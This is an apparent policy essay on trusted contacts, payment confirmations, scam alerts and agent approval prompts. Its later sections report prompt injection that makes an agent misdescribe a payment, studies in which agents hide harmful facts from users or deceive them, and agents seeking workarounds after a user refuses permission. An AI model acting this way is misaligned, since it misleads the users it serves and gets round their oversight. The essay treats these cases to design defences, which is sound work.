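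A broker could test whether trusted contacts reduce fraud losses while still letting every customer name one. It could randomly assign half its new customers to see the usual question asking for a contact and half to see a more persuasive version, then compare fraud losses between the two groups, including customers who named nobody. Because the assignment would be random, lower losses in the second group would be evidence that the extra contacts had helped.

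The groups would have to be large, though the largest American brokers have millions of customers. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 6% of investors believed that an investment scam had targeted them in the past year, and 55% of those lost money, or 3.3% of all investors. If the better question raised take-up by 20 percentage points, and having a contact halved the risk for those extra people, the share of customers losing money would fall only from 3.3% to about 3.0%. The broker would need roughly 45,000 customers in each group to detect that difference reliably.

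### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that lets a user aged 18 or over name one other adult (at least 19 in South Korea) as a contact. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature only becomes active if they accept within a week. By contrast, brokers do not have to tell a contact that a customer has named them, so a relative may first learn of the role from a worrying phone call.

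Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious risk. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the user's trusted contact, encourages the user to get in touch with that person first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.

A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to have that conversation. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

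An hour is fast compared with a broker's two business days, but the broker has usually stopped the payment before it calls, so the customer's money is safe even if the call goes to voicemail. OpenAI has no way to keep a user safe during the review, or overnight if the contact is asleep, so ChatGPT still has to direct users in crisis to helplines and emergency services.

The May announcement covers only self-harm, and OpenAI does not appear to have since extended the feature to delusion or mania. The feature would therefore have done nothing for Allan Brooks unless he had also talked about harming himself.

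Extending these alerts beyond suicide risk would be difficult because contacts might have to judge whether a friend's ideas are true. They can ask how a friend who may be suicidal is doing without making that judgement, but they would have to form a view of a worrying theory about mathematics, and some of Brooks's own friends found his exciting. The alert might work better if it reported only behaviour. A message saying that Brooks was using ChatGPT for 14 hours a day would have given a friend a reason to visit, whatever the friend thought of his theory.

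### Finding and setting it up

Four months after the launch, an NPR reporter who used ChatGPT had never received a notice about Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked, according to *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). When a colleague opened a new account, nothing in the sign-up process mentioned the feature.

The colleague asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice. It replied that it could see no such feature for that situation and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted that the feature belonged to ChatGPT. It then explained that it can't notify anyone unless users have set up the feature in advance in the settings.

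OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice conversations, but that the company was working on adding them. It said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when someone types about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers, so it can't be compared with the 42% figure for investors.

Brooks's case had already shown that a model can be wrong about what its own company does. Here the error would have made a user miss the chance to sign up. A fixed message or menu entry that appears whenever someone asks about contacts or emergencies would be more reliable than the model's answers about the product.

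The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention charity, tried the setup and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. NPR's own test suggests that most people would have trouble earlier, because they don't know the setting exists.

### Alerts to the parents of teenagers

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier system for parents and teenagers who have both agreed to link their ChatGPT accounts. If OpenAI's systems detect possible harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent by email, text and phone notification if they see signs of acute distress. Parents can opt out. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent then receives a notice.

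OpenAI said at the launch that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but that it preferred this to staying silent. It also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

| | Broker's trusted contact | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | ChatGPT's alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Customer | Adult user | Parent and teenager together |
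| Does the contact have to agree? | No | Yes, within a week | Yes |
| What can prompt a message | Suspected exploitation, poor health, loss of contact | Possible serious risk of self-harm | Signs of acute distress |
| Who decides to send it | The broker's staff | Trained reviewers | Trained reviewers |
| What the contact learns | The concern and relevant account information | That self-harm came up | What OpenAI thinks a parent needs to know |
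| Can the user leave quietly? | Yes | Yes | No, the parent receives a notice |

Parents have more power than the other contacts because they can set quiet hours and have authority over the child at home. An alert to a kind parent is therefore more useful, but an alert is also more dangerous if the parent is causing the distress. A teenager whose parents do not know he is gay, for example, could face questions about why he is unhappy, even if the alert omits the subject of the chat.

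The alerts reach only families that link their accounts. A teenager who wants to avoid them can open a second account or use another company's chatbot. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it sends, how many are false alarms or how many parents respond.

### When the contact is the abuser

The person with the best opportunity to exploit a customer is often someone the customer trusts. In the BankSafe pilot, the culprit was usually a relative. If a nephew is taking his aunt's savings and is also her trusted contact, he learns that the firm is suspicious when the broker calls him.

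FINRA's exception solves part of this problem, because a firm need not notify someone it suspects. But the firm has to suspect the right person first, and a relative who is exploiting the customer may be charming and give the most helpful answers. NASAA's backup contact would help, since the firm could call the second person if the first seemed compromised, or call both and compare their answers.

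The main worry with trusted contacts for a chatbot is violent or controlling partners. Such a partner could insist on being the contact, and would then learn that the user was in distress and had been talking about it. OpenAI limits the harm by leaving the transcript out of the alert and letting users change their contact at any time. Its announcement does not mention an exception for cases where the conversation shows that the contact is dangerous.

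The reviewers could make such an exception fairly easily by checking, before they send an alert, whether the user has described the contact as a threat. If so, they could offer a domestic-violence helpline instead. They are already looking at the case, and a user who is frightened of a partner may well have told ChatGPT. A broker has much less information, because they see only payments and hear only what the customer chooses to say.

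### Users who hide their distress

An alert system may discourage the honesty it depends on. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. For months she had discussed her struggles with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

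Trusted Contact did not exist then, and her case can be used to argue for or against it. Her mother might have learned from an alert what nobody else knew. But she may have confided in a chatbot because it would not tell her mother, in which case she would probably have left the feature off or said less.

Since the feature is optional, people who dislike the idea can ignore it and go on talking. That protects their willingness to confide, but the system doesn't cover them. The feature suits people who have already told someone about their suicidal thoughts. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organisation, members of its peer-support groups said they wanted to be able to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never opened up to anyone may be more reluctant.

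It would be hard to tell from chat records whether alerts make people hide their feelings. If users mentioned suicide less often after naming a contact, they might be feeling better or being more careful about what they typed. OpenAI would have to ask them, for instance through a confidential survey run by outside researchers.

Fraud victims also hide things from their bank, but the bank still sees the payment. OpenAI has nothing to detect if a user keeps quiet or moves to another chatbot.

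### People with nobody to name

Many of the people who most need a trusted contact have few people to choose from. Among the scam targets DeLiema and colleagues surveyed, those who were single, divorced or widowed were more likely to have nobody to discuss an offer with. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, people who lost money averaged 4.5 and the others 4.0. The difference is modest, and losing money to a scam may itself make people feel more alone, but it suggests that a system that relies on friends may work less well for the people who lose money.

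Other people have family and friends but do not want to trouble them. Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. When asked to name a contact, they may feel they are being asked to choose someone to burden. She doubted that a chatbot could help someone past that belief, or choose a suitable contact as carefully as a trained therapist would.

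People with no friend or relative to name could choose someone else as their contact. OpenAI's announcement mentions caregivers, and a support worker or a member of a peer group could also agree to the role. Charities could offer volunteers for people who have nobody else, although a volunteer would know little about the person and would need someone to take over at night. Brokers can turn to adult protective services, which are state agencies, but those agencies deal with harm that someone has caused.

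### The cost of a false alert

A mistaken alert to a relative can damage a relationship, whereas a mistaken on-screen warning annoys only the user. A son who hears that his mother may be the victim of a scam, when she had decided to help a friend, might start to doubt that she can manage her money. If a novelist's sister receives a mistaken alert about self-harm, it may cause awkwardness between them, and the sister may take the next alert less seriously. In the formula for deciding when to interrupt, C is therefore much larger for an alert than for an on-screen message, so the company needs stronger evidence before it sends an alert.

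Human review provides some of that evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may still not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing, and it has not published how often its reviewers reject a case.

Telling the user first may be the better protection. A user who sees the warning can call the contact and explain in their own words, so the official message comes as no surprise. A user in real danger may also find it easier to call when the alternative is a message from OpenAI. In both cases the user and the contact talk, which is the purpose of the feature.

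### Naming a contact at sign-up or in a crisis

People can choose a trusted contact when they open an account or when they are already in trouble. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Brokers' experience suggests that people will name a contact when they open an account, since 65% of investors who have a trusted contact did so then.

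But a choice made at sign-up goes out of date. Couples separate and friends move away, so a company that asks only once could end up alerting a user's former husband years later. Hundreds of millions of people also opened ChatGPT accounts before the feature existed, so a question at sign-up would never reach them. Asking existing users from time to time would solve both problems. Brokers are supposed to do this in their update letters, and NASAA wants them to do it every year.

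A user who is asked to name a trusted contact during a crisis can see the point of it. But the contact has up to a week to accept, so a person who names someone tonight may have no protection for days. Somebody in despair may also choose badly or feel unable to choose. At that moment ChatGPT would do better to offer a button that opens a message to a friend, which needs no invitation or acceptance, and leave the trusted-contact settings until the user is calmer.

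Naming a trusted contact early also lets people make a decision they might resist later, but OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time. Someone who sees the warning and doesn't want the alert sent may be able to delete the contact while the reviewers are still reading. OpenAI could delay removals by a day. This would help a person who had asked in advance for others to step in during a crisis, even over their objections, but it would prevent a person whose contact had become violent from removing them immediately. OpenAI could let users choose between immediate and delayed removal at sign-up, based on which risk worries them more, and the reviewers could still withhold an alert from a contact who appeared dangerous.

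The same decision is easier for businesses that run AI agents. An owner can name a colleague whom the software alerts if the owner doesn't respond to a held payment or an unusual series of deletions. Confidentiality is less of a problem because both people work for the firm and the alert concerns its own systems. The colleague also needs the authority, which no customer's trusted contact has, to stop the agent without waiting for the owner to agree.

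## Step-up confirmation and checks through a second channel

Naming a trusted contact brings another person into the decision. More often, a bank requires extra proof from the customer before a risky payment, a practice called step-up confirmation. Someone paying the usual gas bill may only need to log in, while someone sending £4,000 to a new account must also enter a code or approve the payment on a phone. Some of these checks are out-of-band, meaning that they use a different channel from the one the request came through, such as a phone call about an emailed invoice.

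AI agents now ask for similar confirmation before they buy, send or delete things, and researchers have begun to measure how carefully people respond.

### What a confirmation can establish

A bank can check whether the right person is making a payment, whether the payment is the one that person intends, and whether the story behind it is true. Most of the technology deals with the first two checks.

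Banks use one-time codes to check identity. The bank texts a six-digit number to the customer's phone, and whoever enters it must have the phone or be in touch with someone who does. Criminals therefore try to get victims to pass the code on. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes criminals who pose as courier companies and ask for a small redelivery fee. Some victims gave up their codes, and their cards were then added to someone else's Google Pay or Apple Pay.

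Banks can also show the customer the amount and payee and generate a code that works only for that combination. European rules have required this for many online payments since 2019, and Britain kept the requirement after leaving the EU. This helps check that the payment is the one the customer intended. If a criminal changes the account number after the customer has approved the payment, the code stops working. A victim who expects to pay a S$3 redelivery fee may also notice that the screen shows S$3,000.

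Neither code helps when the real customer wants to pay the criminal. The victim of an investment scam has the right phone, and the screen shows the amount and payee the victim intends. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore.

To learn whether the story is true, the bank needs information from outside the payment, such as who owns the account, whether the supplier changed banks, or whether the police already suspect the payee.

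### Matching the name to the account

Confirmation of payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. In Australia, the check runs when a customer pays an account for the first time, according to Australian Payments Plus, which designed and built the service. If the names match or nearly match, as with "Smyth" and "Smith", the customer sees the account holder's name. If a private person's name doesn't match, the customer gets a warning, but the bank hides the real name to protect privacy.

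The Payment Systems Regulator says the check now covers more than 99% of transactions through Faster Payments and CHAPS, the British system for large transfers. In 2021 the regulator found that the check had reduced accidental payments to the wrong account. The scams it was supposed to prevent had nevertheless increased. The regulator concluded that they would have increased even more without the check, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. That is plausible, since fraud was moving online during the pandemic, but it depends on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. *TTF Response to PSRs Consultation on Confirmation of Payee* (2021), from the campaign group Transparency Task Force, argues that the check achieved less than it should have because hardly anyone had explained it to customers.

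British figures for 2025 fit what one would expect from a name check. Losses to invoice scams, impersonation scams and fraudsters posing as chief executives fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams, in which the name is more likely to match the account, reached record highs. But UK Finance credits the falls to the industry's spending on prevention and to customer education in general, so it is unclear how much name checks contributed.

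Australians used Confirmation of Payee more than 150 million times in its first year, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026). Customers spend about three times as long looking at a "no match" result as at a match, so they seem to notice it. By July, customers of one institution had abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a mismatch, up from 450,000 in March. The published count of abandoned payments going to listed criminal accounts was "more than 10,000" in both months, so the extra 120,000 provide little evidence about fraud.

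The Australian bank ANZ reports that customers abandoned 476,000 payments between October 2025 and June 2026, and that their scam losses fell by about 24%. The name check can't be the only cause of that fall, because the bank had other measures running at the same time and scam losses also fell by 17.9% in Singapore over a similar period.

A name mismatch helped a customer in Newcastle, New South Wales, uncover a scam. The customer was about to pay $6,000 to a business that looked legitimate, but its name didn't match the one on the account. Branch staff suggested checking the firm's registration number and insurance, and the customer came back the next day having confirmed that it was a scam. The mismatch alone proved little, because many honest firms trade under a name that differs from the one on their account, but it gave the customer a reason to check.

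Fraudsters can prepare for this too. They can tell the victim to expect a mismatch, or ask for the payment in the name of the account's real holder and describe that person as the firm's treasurer.

### Calling back on a known number

NAB advises customers who see a mismatch to stop and contact the payee using details they found themselves, because calling a number in a fraudulent email would connect them to the fraudster.

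Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or senior manager and ask for a payment, cost victims in Singapore S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to police figures. That was almost three times as much as a year earlier. The average loss across the 262 cases was about S$219,000. Victims who were sent false changes to a supplier's bank details typically discovered the fraud only after paying, when the real supplier chased the unpaid bill or when they finally checked with the supplier.

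In another 391 cases, criminals used stolen WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money, often as an emergency loan. Most victims realised they had been scammed only after asking the real owner. In both kinds of scam, the victim would have avoided the loss by making the same call before paying. But these figures include only people who paid, so we can't tell from them how many others called first and kept their money. There seems to be no trial measuring how much call-backs save.

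Calling the payee to confirm a payment works against impersonation, but in a romance or investment scam the payee is the fraudster, and the call gives them another chance to persuade the customer. The customer needs to ask someone uninvolved, such as a regulator or Singapore's 24-hour ScamShield helpline (1799).

Fraudsters also pose as banks, so customers need a way to check that a caller really is from their bank. Singapore's major retail banks have started sending a notification through their apps when they call a customer, who can open the app to check. The police also plan to test a single number prefix for their calls to the public.

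### Singapore's text alerts

Singapore's police and banks also contact people who have not asked for a check. The police's Anti-Scam Centre and five banks automatically exchange information to find customers who may be in the middle of a scam. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 300 Ongoing Scams*, they sent more than 2,200 text messages to over 2,100 suspected victims in January and February 2026. The police say this foiled more than 300 scams and averted about S$24 million in potential losses.

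Unlike a one-time code, such a text can give victims new information, namely that someone outside the scam suspects fraud, even if they pass every identity check.

The police describe the S$24 million as money that could otherwise have gone to scammers, but they don't explain how they calculated it. Dividing it by 300 gives about S$80,000 per foiled scam. The average loss per reported scam in the first half of 2026 was about S$24,400, and the median was S$1,350. Even investment scams averaged about S$75,000. At the average reported loss, 300 scams would total about S$7.3 million. The police estimate may therefore include all the money that victims were planning to send or still had available.

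The higher figure could still be right. Banks may find it easier to spot victims sending large amounts, and a victim who has already lost S$20,000 might well have lost another S$80,000. But some recipients would have stopped sending money even without the text.

The texts foiled about one scam for every seven people alerted. The other six may have been making legitimate payments, may have already stopped, or may have ignored the message. It would help to know how many people sent more money to the same account after receiving the text, and the banks could count them from their records.

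Scams also often begin with a text supposedly from the police. Someone who receives a genuine alert should therefore call the bank or the helpline on a number found somewhere other than the alert, which should not contain a link or a request for any details.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

A typical agent asks for confirmation just before an action that affects the outside world. *Morae* (2025), which describes a system that pauses agents so users can make choices, reproduces one such rule. The rule requires a web-browsing agent to get final approval before it completes a purchase, deletes something or sends a message, but not before a minor step such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

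Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too.

A better test is whether people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who get through that many prompts may be quicker to click from the start.

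An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so asking people to review everything it passed would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would also have brought back all the interruptions.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The results in its earlier engineering report were less favorable. The check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Anthropic's agent had attempted in real use, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

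Users do seem to pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, though some rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Plans are easier to understand than commands and appear less often.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

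*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software may be wrong to treat each approval as a sign of trust. It also points out that agents look for another way to do the task when a user refuses permission. This is useful if the user objected to one command, but not if they objected to the whole idea.

### Approving things nobody asked for

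Programmers are used to permission prompts, but most future users of agents will not be programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group had to approve every action. Another saw only the ten actions that a model had selected, which included all seven extras. The remaining participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The table shows how often people approved each extra when asked.

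| Action nobody had asked for | Approving every action | Model selects what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
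| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least strict. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when asked. The last column overstates how permissive this group was because it leaves out people who had chosen "never". But even counting everyone, 60% of the extras went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the others. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt already protected.

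The group that saw ten prompts approved slightly more extras than the group that saw 18, so the results don't fit the simple explanation that people approve too much because they see too many prompts. But the sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, so they can't show what happens over a working day.

An approval was also not always a mistake, since someone might be glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for. And the comparison was not fully random, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with its own rules.

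### When the agent writes the confirmation

An agent that writes its own confirmation request may be repeating text planted by an attacker. The request may then describe a harmful action as a routine part of the task, or leave out the detail that would have worried the user. The user then answers in good faith, based on a misleading description of the action.

Users are bad at noticing when an agent is deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts were often easier to fool than other participants. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and let users check the facts quickly.

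Agents can leave out important facts even when nobody has attacked them. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-using agents on tasks where one page contained a fact that made the next step harmful. In one set of tests, the agent always received that page before deciding, yet it took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. In three sets of results, agents acted without telling the user about the fact in 14.5% to 76.7% of runs, and told the user in fewer than 2%.

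The remedy is to take the details from the action itself. The software that will send the payment has the real amount and account number, and it can copy them to the user's screen without involving the agent. An attacker who controls what the agent writes still can't change what that software displays. The notice has to appear somewhere the agent can't write, such as a separate app, because otherwise the agent could imitate it.

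Anthropic applies the same idea to its automated check. The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The check performed worse when engineers included them.

Some products ask only "Allow this action?", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), but showing the full command can be almost as uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine and does not show what the file contains.

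Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a reviewer needs to see. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

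Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
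| The same facts, arranged to show the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing exact details reduced harmful approvals, and adding the history reduced them further. The benefit of arranging the facts differently is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. The other estimates are also imprecise, because only 20 people saw each display.

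Even with the best display, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Blocking by software did better in a separate test. A monitor that tracked where each file came from cut one agent's harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. So software should block what clearly breaks the user's instructions and leave the cases it can't settle to people.

### Two confirmations for one payment

Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay the £240 deposit on a holiday cottage. An attacker has planted text in the listing, and the agent prepares a payment of £1,240 to a J. Marsh.

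In the chat, the agent tells her that the cottage deposit is ready and asks, "Are you sure?" She says yes because she wants the cottage. That was never in doubt, but the agent takes her answer as confirmation and pays J. Marsh.

With a separate channel, her bank reads the payment order and sends a notice to the app on her phone: "Pay £1,240 to J. Marsh, a new payee?" She was expecting £240 and the name of a letting company, so either the amount or the payee could alert her that something is wrong. The notice would be better if it also quoted her original request for a £240 deposit, because she could then compare the two without relying on memory. She has to approve the payment on a device that the agent can't operate, or the agent could approve it for her.

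The phone prompt is the better check, but it can fail. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the exact details still approved 43% of harmful requests, though many of those requests were harder to judge than this one.

Now suppose that nobody has tampered with the agent, but the cottage doesn't exist. The fraudster lists it for £240 and gives the correct name for the account. The phone shows exactly what she expects, the name check finds a match and she approves the payment. Both confirmations fail because she intended to make this payment. She could discover the fraud only by checking that the cottage exists, for instance by asking the local tourist office.

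### Signed payment mandates

An agent that shops while its owner is asleep can't ask them for confirmation at the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets the owner give permission in advance. In April 2026, Google released a version that supports purchases without the owner present and handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments, according to PPC Land.

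AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. Each mandate is cryptographically signed, so any later change to it is detectable. There is one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay.

If the owner is present, she sees the final basket and price and signs for that purchase. If she is away, she signs a set of limits instead, such as allowing the agent to buy running shoes in her size for up to £90 before Friday. When the agent finds a pair, it signs for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check that the purchase falls within her limits. The agent may not try another purchase under the same permission unless the first was rejected, which is meant to stop it from buying the shoes twice.

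The owner has to give her permission on what the protocol calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. AP2 requires this because its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and so treats every agent as a possible attacker.

A signature proves that the owner agreed to the limits, not that the purchase is a good one. A manipulated agent could still buy poor shoes from a bad shop for £89. The limits also have to be tight, since an owner who allows "anything useful for the trip, up to £2,000" leaves an attacker many ways to misuse the money.

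The protocol also can't detect authorised fraud. If a fake shop deceives the owner, she will sign a valid mandate to pay it. Yan's participants mostly avoided deciding in advance and chose "ask" for more than four-fifths of their rules. People may be just as reluctant to set firm limits for a shopping agent, or may set loose ones to avoid being bothered.

### Checking a belief outside the chat

A chatbot user with a mistaken belief is in the same position as the woman with the fake cottage. Nobody doubts who the user is or what the user means, so the check has to test whether the story is true. The user can't do that by asking the chatbot "Are you sure?", just as the woman couldn't by asking the fraudster.

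The rule about known phone numbers applies here too. If the chatbot recommends the expert, writes the email and explains how to interpret the reply, it has influenced every stage of the check. The user should choose whom to ask and describe the claim in plain words, leaving out the chatbot's praise.

The right person to ask depends on the belief. A sister can say whether her brother has been sleeping and seems like himself, but she probably can't judge his number theory. A mathematician can, but may not answer a stranger's email. Most of the experts Allan Brooks wrote to didn't reply.

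Some claims can be tested without expert opinion. ChatGPT had told Brooks that his theory could break encryption. A friend could have encrypted a short message with standard software and kept the key. Brooks could have read the message if the theory worked, and ChatGPT's enthusiasm could not have changed the result. It helps to write down beforehand what would count as failure, because a chatbot that agrees too readily may describe a failed test as a promising start.

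Someone who consults a fresh model, as Brooks eventually did, should leave out the old conversation, give the model the claim and the evidence, and ask what is wrong with them. Asking "Why are experts ignoring my discovery?" assumes the discovery is real. The closest evidence for leaving out the old conversation is Anthropic's finding that its checking model did better without the agent's explanations. But that model was judging commands, and nobody appears to have tested whether a second opinion from a fresh model changes what deluded users believe.

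Outside checks work worst when the belief itself gives the person a reason to dismiss the answer. A man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him will expect them to deny it, just as a victim coached by a scammer expects the bank to call the payment a scam. He may still listen to someone he trusted before the belief began, so who he checks with matters more than the quality of the evidence.

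## Who pays for a missed or mistaken interruption

The formula for when to interrupt includes everyone's losses, but a firm mostly considers its own. If customers lose the money when a bank misses a fraud, the bank has little financial reason to delay payments and irritate honest people.

The formula can allow for this. Let s be the share of a fraud loss that the bank bears, and t the share it bears of the cost of interrupting an honest customer. Interrupting then pays, for the bank, when the probability of fraud is above

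p\* = tC / (tC + s × eL)

Let s be the share of the harm from a missed fraud that falls on the bank, and t the bank's share of the harm from a mistaken interruption. If s and t are equal, the threshold that is best for the bank is also the one that takes everyone's harm into account. The bank interrupts too seldom if s is smaller than t, and too often if s is larger. Britain changed s for most of its banks in October 2024.

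### Britain's refund duty

Before then, refunds depended on a voluntary code that many large banks signed from 2019 onward. In 2023, signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while firms outside the code refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The 17% figure excludes TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

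Since 7 October 2024, nearly every British bank and payment firm has had to refund scam victims, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The victim's bank pays first and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam much harder to resist. The duty doesn't cover payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges or to another account that the customer controls.

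The table uses the earlier example, in which an average fraud costs £2,300, an interruption works 30% of the time and a mistaken interruption costs £10. It assumes that the bank bears the whole £10 through staff time, complaints and lost business.

| Sending bank | Share of the loss it bears | Probability of fraud at which interrupting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds nobody | 0% | Never |
| Outside the code, 2023 | 17% | 7.9% |
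| Under the refund duty | 50% | 2.8% |
| Signed up to the code, 2023 | 68% | 2.1% |

Banks outside the code gained a much stronger reason to question outgoing payments. Signatories' incentive may have weakened slightly because another bank now pays half, a possibility Frontier Economics raises in its technical report. Every bank also gained a new reason to look for criminals among its own account holders.

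### A 21% fall in fraud

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the duty, commissioned the evaluation. Frontier collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and also used surveys and 25 interviews. It compared April to December 2023 with the first 12 months of the duty, and adjusted for the rise in fraud each summer. It excluded the months in between because banks knew the duty was coming and may have begun to prepare.

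The value of scam payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of small purchase scams.

The fall is compatible with the 19% rise that UK Finance reported for 2025, because Frontier dates a fraud to when the victim paid, not when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the duty began. For a fair comparison of the two periods, Frontier counted only scams reported within six months, which make up about 80% of the value. UK Finance (2026) objects that this undercounts romance and investment scams. Frontier accepts that it cannot yet say whether the duty reduced slow frauds, the kind most like long chatbot conversations.

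It is also hard to prove that the duty caused the fall, since it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. But firms tend to improve after an unusually bad nine months anyway, and some had started with weak controls and were catching up. The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, attributes the fall to the policy more firmly than Frontier does.

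Two other measures could have contributed, and the evaluation covers neither. Name checks already applied to about 90% of transactions before 2023, so their later expansion probably explains little. The effect of banks' power to delay suspicious payments is harder to rule out. That power began only 23 days after the refund duty, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. The two may also work best together, since the duty gives banks a reason to use the power.

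### More controls and more friction

Most firms reported monitoring payments more closely, and many added targeted warnings or specialist teams to talk to customers. Firms not covered by the old code were the most likely to describe new measures. At one, the chief executive led a review that produced new detection models and a system for holding risky payments, and losses were about 50% below forecast.

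Since October 2023 the regulator has also published tables that compare banks' fraud and refund rates. Banks used them to measure themselves against competitors but rarely cited them as a reason to act. If AI companies respond the same way, publishing figures on users in distress would change their behavior less than having to pay for the harm.

The new controls also got in the way of honest customers. One firm told Frontier that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another company reported that the share of customers completing a certain kind of payment fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank began asking them to use a card reader. The volume of Faster Payments still grew by 12%, so the controls didn't drive people away from the system.

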